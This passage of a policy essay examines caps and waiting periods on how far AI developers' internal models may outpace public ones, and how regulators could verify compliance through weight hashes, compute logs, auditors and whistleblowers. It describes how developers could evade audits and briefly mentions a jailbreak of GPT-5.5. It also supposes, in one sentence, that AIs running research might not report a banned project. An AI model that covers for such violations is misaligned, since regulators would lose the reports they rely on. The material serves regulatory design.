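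Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times as much as China. If three American companies each spent half a unit on research, the ratio would still be 15. This part of the argument also applies to a release rule, because releasing a model gives a rival its answers but not the chips to run millions of copies.

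Parrack raises three objections to his own case. First, China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, and one company's advantage over another is much smaller. Four equal Chinese companies together would have slightly more computing power than an American company with 3.5 times as much as each of them. Second, export controls on chips might fail. If the national ratio fell from nine to three, the advantage in research speed under Tadepalli's formula would drop from about 2.7 to 1.6. Third, the United States might lose its lead by slowing down more than planned. These objections suggest that the United States could keep its lead under a cap only while chip controls hold and somebody is watching Chinese progress closely.

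According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China could steal a model built in a race almost as soon as it was finished. A slower pace could leave the United States with a larger usable lead if companies spent the extra time on security.

People disagree about how much losing the lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous poorly supported, because its proponents don't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count.

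### Revenue and computing power

A release usually brings in money, which pays for the next model and, as Wang points out, helps American companies attract engineers. But it also uses chips that could be used for research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and another 4% to run the classifiers that check for misuse. When the share for customers rises to 51%, the share for classifiers rises to 11%, so about one chip runs safeguards for every five that serve customers.

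A company with few spare chips may prefer to keep a large model for research and sell a cheaper one. If a release rule covered only finished models, the company could avoid it by never finishing the large one, which would also save the cost of refusal training, customer software and a launch.

A cap that counts every model in real internal use closes this route but creates a different burden. Companies build some models for a single research purpose, and these may have no market. If one exceeded the limit, the company would have to prepare it for release anyway, release another model of similar ability, or stop using it. Some companies would probably respond by building fewer experimental models.

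### Leaders and laggards

The same rule can take away one company's lead and help another. Suppose a leading company's public model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast, and its new model makes them 2.1 times as fast. A company that is behind has no model of its own better than the leader's public one, so its researchers rent that. The table uses these invented numbers to show how much research each company completes in 60 days, measured in days of unaided work.

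| What happens to the new model | Leader | Laggard | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research use, no release | 126 | 108 | 18 days |
| Internal research use and immediate release | 126 | 126 | None |
| Neither research use nor release | 108 | 108 | None |
| Immediate release, but the leader can't use it for research | 108 | 126 | −18 days |

The leader loses its 18-day advantage whether it releases the model or holds it back, but only holding back slows its research. The laggard gains from a release and loses nothing when the leader waits. The last row, in which the leader falls behind a company using its own product, could occur if only one company waits, as in Anthropic's trial.

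These differences affect which companies will support a cap. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more computing power from research to serving customers, and Leicht notes the cynical reading that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company in that position gives up little by accepting limits on research, so its support is poor evidence that the leading developer would also give up little.

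One of IFP's criteria is that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Voluntary caps do badly by that standard because only the cautious companies adopt them. A law covering all American developers would fix this within the United States, but it would still put the country at a disadvantage to any country without such a law.

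## Finding out whether a developer complies

A developer that secretly breaks a cap keeps an advantage that its rivals have given up, so a law without enforcement would reward cheating. Caps and waiting periods depend on different facts, but a regulator enforcing both has to know which models a developer has, when it trained them, how capable they are, what its staff do with them and what the public can use.

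| Fact | Cap on the capability margin | Waiting period before AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal models exist | Needed | Needed |
| When the developer trained each one | Not needed | Needed |
| How capable each one is | Needed | Needed only if the rule exempts small improvements |
| What staff use it for | Needed, at least to tell real work from testing | Needed |
| What the public can use | Needed | Not needed |

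A regulator can find out what the public can use by buying access, but it needs information from inside the company for everything else. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on sale produces evidence whether or not its developer cooperates, because users report problems, researchers test it and competitors examine it. A model that only staff use produces no such evidence.

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. It also notes that the US government has no visibility into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

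### Filing a checkpoint's fingerprint

Under annawang's waiting period, the clock for a checkpoint starts when the developer files a hash of the checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor. A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. The developer can therefore file the hash without revealing the weights.

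Suppose a developer files a hash of a model's weights on 1 March under a 60-day waiting period, and its researchers start using the model on 30 April. In May the auditor goes to a machine running the model, hashes the weights there and compares the result with the hash on file. If the two match, these exact weights existed by 1 March, because nobody could have computed the hash without them.

The developer can't shorten its wait by filing early, because it can't hash weights that don't exist yet, and filing late only makes the wait longer. The filing date is therefore a safer start for the waiting period than the end of training, for which the regulator might have only the company's word.

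Companies often convert a finished model to lower numerical precision so that it runs faster. The converted model behaves almost identically but has a new hash, so a rule requiring an exact hash match would make the developer wait again. A regulator could instead let the developer file its conversion program with the original weights, and the auditor could rerun the conversion to confirm the result.

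Hashes are only useful if somebody checks them. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install other people's software, would detect that an attacker had altered a package. Hashes or digital signatures could reveal such changes, but fewer than half of the programs checked for tampering by default with a lockfile, a file that records which packages to install. Only two verified every package they downloaded. A registry of model hashes would also be useless if auditors never compared it with the models running on the developer's machines.

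A matching hash doesn't show how capable a model is, what staff did with it, or whether the company has other models. An auditor can look for unregistered models by checking machines at random. If an unregistered model runs on 1% of the machines, checking 50 machines has about a 40% chance of finding it, and checking 300 has about a 95% chance. This works only for machines the auditor knows about.

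Advance notice of large training runs would let a regulator ask about any run that never led to a filing. In January 2025, METR recommended that developers get better at forecasting a model's capabilities before they train it. With both a notice and a forecast, a regulator would know roughly what capabilities to expect and when.

### Tracing the work a model did

A regulator could learn what staff used each model for by examining records of what the company's chips were doing. Larsen and Dean designed a four-step scheme of this kind to support their limit on research compute.

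The company begins by logging every job. The entry for a research job records its owner, the chips and time it used, and its code and datasets. When staff use an AI model, the entry records which model they used, how much text it processed and, normally, the full transcript. Each research job's entry links to any AI agent that started it, and each internal AI session's entry links to any research job it launched.

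Next, the company converts its different chips to a common unit and estimates how much of its compute is idle. It uses both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

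To check compliance with a waiting period, an auditor needs the links between log entries more than the totals. The auditor could start with a research job, follow the link back to the agent that launched it, find out which model the agent ran on, and look up when the developer filed that model's hash. The log would need to include the hash as well as the model's name, since the developer chooses the name. If an engineer copies code from a chat window and starts the job by hand, there is no link to follow, and the auditor would have to search the transcripts for matching code.

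The random sample is a reasonable check on mislabelled projects. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects, drawn in proportion to compute, would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the share was only 2%, one sample would include a mislabelled project 45% of the time, but six samples over twelve weeks would do so 97% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise that the sampled project was capabilities research.

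Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against significant attempts to cheat. That figure is an estimate for a scheme they had just proposed, and in the blog version they write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

Even if the figure is right, a 6% error matters much more for a waiting period than for a limit on compute. Suppose the error lets a company with a million chips misreport 60,000 of them. Under a 15% cap on research compute, the company could use 21%, which by Tadepalli's formula would make its research about 16% faster than at 15%. Under a waiting period, it could use all 60,000 chips to run the forbidden model for its researchers, which might defeat most of the rule's purpose.

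Lifland wants auditors to account for all of a company's compute, including any chips it has not declared. Auditors also have to separate the company's own use of a model from its customers' use, because a model the company is banned from using itself may be running legally for customers in the same data centre.

Opinions differ on how soon this will be practical. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not ready to deploy.

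The survey is about treaties between countries that don't trust each other. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can send inspectors into a data centre, demand purchase records and prosecute managers who lie. It can therefore begin with ordinary auditing and add the technical tools as they mature.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two of these tools. In sampled recomputation, the auditor reruns a random selection of a model's answers on a trusted machine, using the registered weights, and checks that the results match. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Neither method detects computation that the company never declared, so Lui would add separate measures for that.

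Research on such methods is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights.

### Deciding what counts as AI R&D

Even with complete logs, an auditor would still have to decide which jobs a waiting period forbids. The table lists examples of work that staff might give to a new model.

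| Task | Likely classification | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a better training algorithm | AI R&D | None |
| Repairing the page where customers pay | Ordinary coding | None |
| Making models run faster on the company's chips | Unclear | Customers get cheaper answers, but researchers can also run more experiments |
| Removing dangerous biology from training data | Unclear | The purpose is safety, but filtering data is also a standard way to improve a model |
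| Building a test that detects deception | Safety research | The company could use the same test to train its next model |
| Writing a display that tracks training runs | Unclear | The task involves no research, but it saves researchers time |

Larsen and Dean's broad definition counts all the unclear cases as capabilities work. This works for a limit on compute, because the company can still do such work within its allowance. A waiting period has no allowance, so the same definition would forbid a lot of routine engineering. Larsen and Dean add that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use work outside the definition to improve its models much.

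A regulator could tell ordinary engineering from AI R&D by looking at where the results go. Speeding up code is ordinary engineering if the code runs only on the machines that serve customers, and AI R&D if researchers use it for their experiments. Kwon and Casper similarly suggest basing duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls the work. They warn that regulators can't easily verify a company's reports about what its systems do.

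A rule could set a mechanical threshold, such as a limit on how much compute a model may use for inference (running the model to answer requests) before the company has met its obligations. For example, it might allow a new model 10,000 chip-hours of internal work during that period, whatever the purpose. An auditor could check compliance from measurements of compute use alone. But the limit would also count harmless work, and a company might still fit a few very valuable research sessions within it.

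The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI R&D from a model's activity "with some iteration", and this seems right for the large, obvious cases. A rule like annawang's, which forbids nearly all internal use, is easier to police than one limited to AI R&D because it only requires distinguishing safety testing from everything else. However, the company gives up more under such a rule.

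### Auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers

The AI Futures Project would ideally give the auditors who check its proposed compute limits the same access as a privileged employee. They could then read transcripts, ask an engineer why a job ran, and visit a machine to compute a hash. There are precedents in other industries. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols to their regulator before testing begins.

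Embedded auditors learn trade secrets, so the law would have to restrict what they may reveal and where they may work next. They may also come to see things as the company does, especially if it pays them. Rotating auditors between companies would help them stay independent but increase the risk that secrets reach a rival.

Outside evaluators are better placed to measure a model's capabilities, but they need time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public documents, quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The longest access it documents among recent models was METR's to GPT-5, which began on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and only just met that standard.

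A cap could require faster work than that. At 48 index points a year, a 3-point cap would leave the developer only 23 days, so it would be in breach before a four-week evaluation had finished. The regulator would have to rely on quick tests or the developer's own scores, then use the full evaluation to identify and punish false scores.

Evaluators also need the right version of the model. Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A hash would show whether evaluators had received the same weights that customers use. It would not cover the filters and software around those weights, so the developer would have to file these too.

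Whistleblowers are most useful for finding what the company leaves out of its records. The AI Futures Project thinks protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff might be sufficient to enforce its proposed compute limits if the penalties are harsh enough. A company gets little benefit from secretly using a banned model unless many researchers use it, and each of them is a potential witness. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 95%, compared with about 18% if only 20 people know.

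Those chances are not independent, because people in the same team share loyalties and fears. Kwon and Casper add that staff have to notice a problem, understand that it breaks the law and risk their careers to report it. Automation will weaken this check further. Once AIs do most of the research, a handful of people could run a banned project, and the AIs may be unwilling or unable to report it.

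### The main loopholes

A developer could leave a model off the register, perhaps by calling it an experiment or a variant of a model already listed. Rules that name particular models make this easier. *Under the Radar* points out that, according to a reportedly leaked letter, the June 2026 export controls covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. Some reports suggest that a successor finished training later that month without any controls. The America First Policy Institute would require disclosure whenever a model matches or exceeds the company's best capabilities, at any stage of development. That rule could still miss smaller research models and specialist models that do badly on the official tests.

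A developer can also hide a gap by understating its internal model's scores. It might submit an early checkpoint for testing, or give the model fewer tools than staff use. Filing hashes prevents the developer from substituting checkpoints, but the auditor has to watch staff at work to find out what tools they have. annawang's penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption gives the developer a reason to test properly, provided the penalty is larger than the value of the extra research time.

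A developer can also move work outside the company. A partner with legal access to a new model could generate training data with it and sell the data back to the developer. Lifland also warns that a developer could do its own AI R&D with another company's public model. To address this, the AI Futures Project suggests, in its proposal for compute limits, that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors could check this by examining contracts and payments as well as chips. External compute is among the loopholes that most worry Larsen and Dean, because a company can drift into using it without intending to deceive anyone.

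A developer could evade a release rule by giving outsiders a weaker model under the same name. It might serve a compressed version, or quietly reduce the computing power used for each answer after the regulator has finished testing. An auditor could rerun some customers' requests on the registered weights and compare the answers, and could repeat the capability tests through an ordinary customer account. The developer must not be able to tell that the account belongs to the auditor, or it could give the auditor better service than other customers.

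Larsen and Dean suggest making disclosures in documents where misreporting has consequences, starting with the safety framework that California requires and then financial reports. They expect managers who could be liable for a false statement to check their own companies more carefully. Those checks would help against conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, but much less if the leadership itself has decided to lie.

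### What existing laws cover

Three sets of rules already deal with internal models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December but is not yet in force. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them. The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's analysis of the texts as they stood in January 2026.

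| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal use | Published framework and regular confidential summaries | Published framework and regular confidential summaries | Risk assessment throughout the model's life |
| When the main report on a model falls due | Before release to a third party | Before release to a third party | When the company places the model on the market |
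| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of the model's life |
| Limit on the internal-public gap | None | None | None |

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a reporting standard meant to satisfy all three. They recommend a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Reports on capabilities and usage would give a regulator much of what it needs to check compliance with a cap, if it could verify them.

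Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, one of which is unclear scope. The two American laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A developer could give a model to 200 researchers for a month and argue that this was still a trial.

The scope of the EU AI Act is harder to determine. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not protect AI that speeds up commercial model development. They also cite a recital under which building a model into a system for the company's own use counts as placing the model on the market. That reading would bring most working internal models under the rules. But they say regulators don't get detailed model reports for purely internal systems,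 because those reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the limits of the Act's scope remain untested.

Static criteria are the second gap. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company may not have had to disclose anything, because it decides which changes are important enough to disclose. The EU's Code names some changes that call for an updated report, including new tools and more computing power per answer, but it also leaves the judgement to the developer. A cap that compares every checkpoint with the public model would remove that discretion, but only if someone outside the company measured the checkpoints.

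The remaining gap is that the regulator doesn't know what the company has. New York requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, but the register lists companies, not their internal models. California has no register. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. California requires an anonymous channel for concerns and protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

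The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but the department would already have to know that a company had a model worth examining. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so a developer could break the rules for years with an internal model without triggering the ban.

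All these rules call for risk management or reports, and none limits the gap. Duties that begin at release can widen it, because a developer can postpone them by postponing the release. A duty to publish a transparency report probably has little effect, since writing one costs little compared with the revenue from a new model. A government review is a bigger obstacle to release. The voluntary US framework allows 30 days for one. If staff keep using the model and improving on it during that time, at the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the review adds about 1.2 points to the gap.

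Lawmakers could require the same paperwork and tests for internal use as for release, as Kwon and Casper suggest for internal systems comparable to those already covered at release. Developers could then no longer put off these duties by delaying a release. Kwon and Casper also list restricting a company's releases until it complies internally as a possible penalty, but this would widen the gap between what its staff and the public can use. A fine scaled to revenue, or personal liability for executives who misreport what their models can do, would punish violations without keeping the model from customers.
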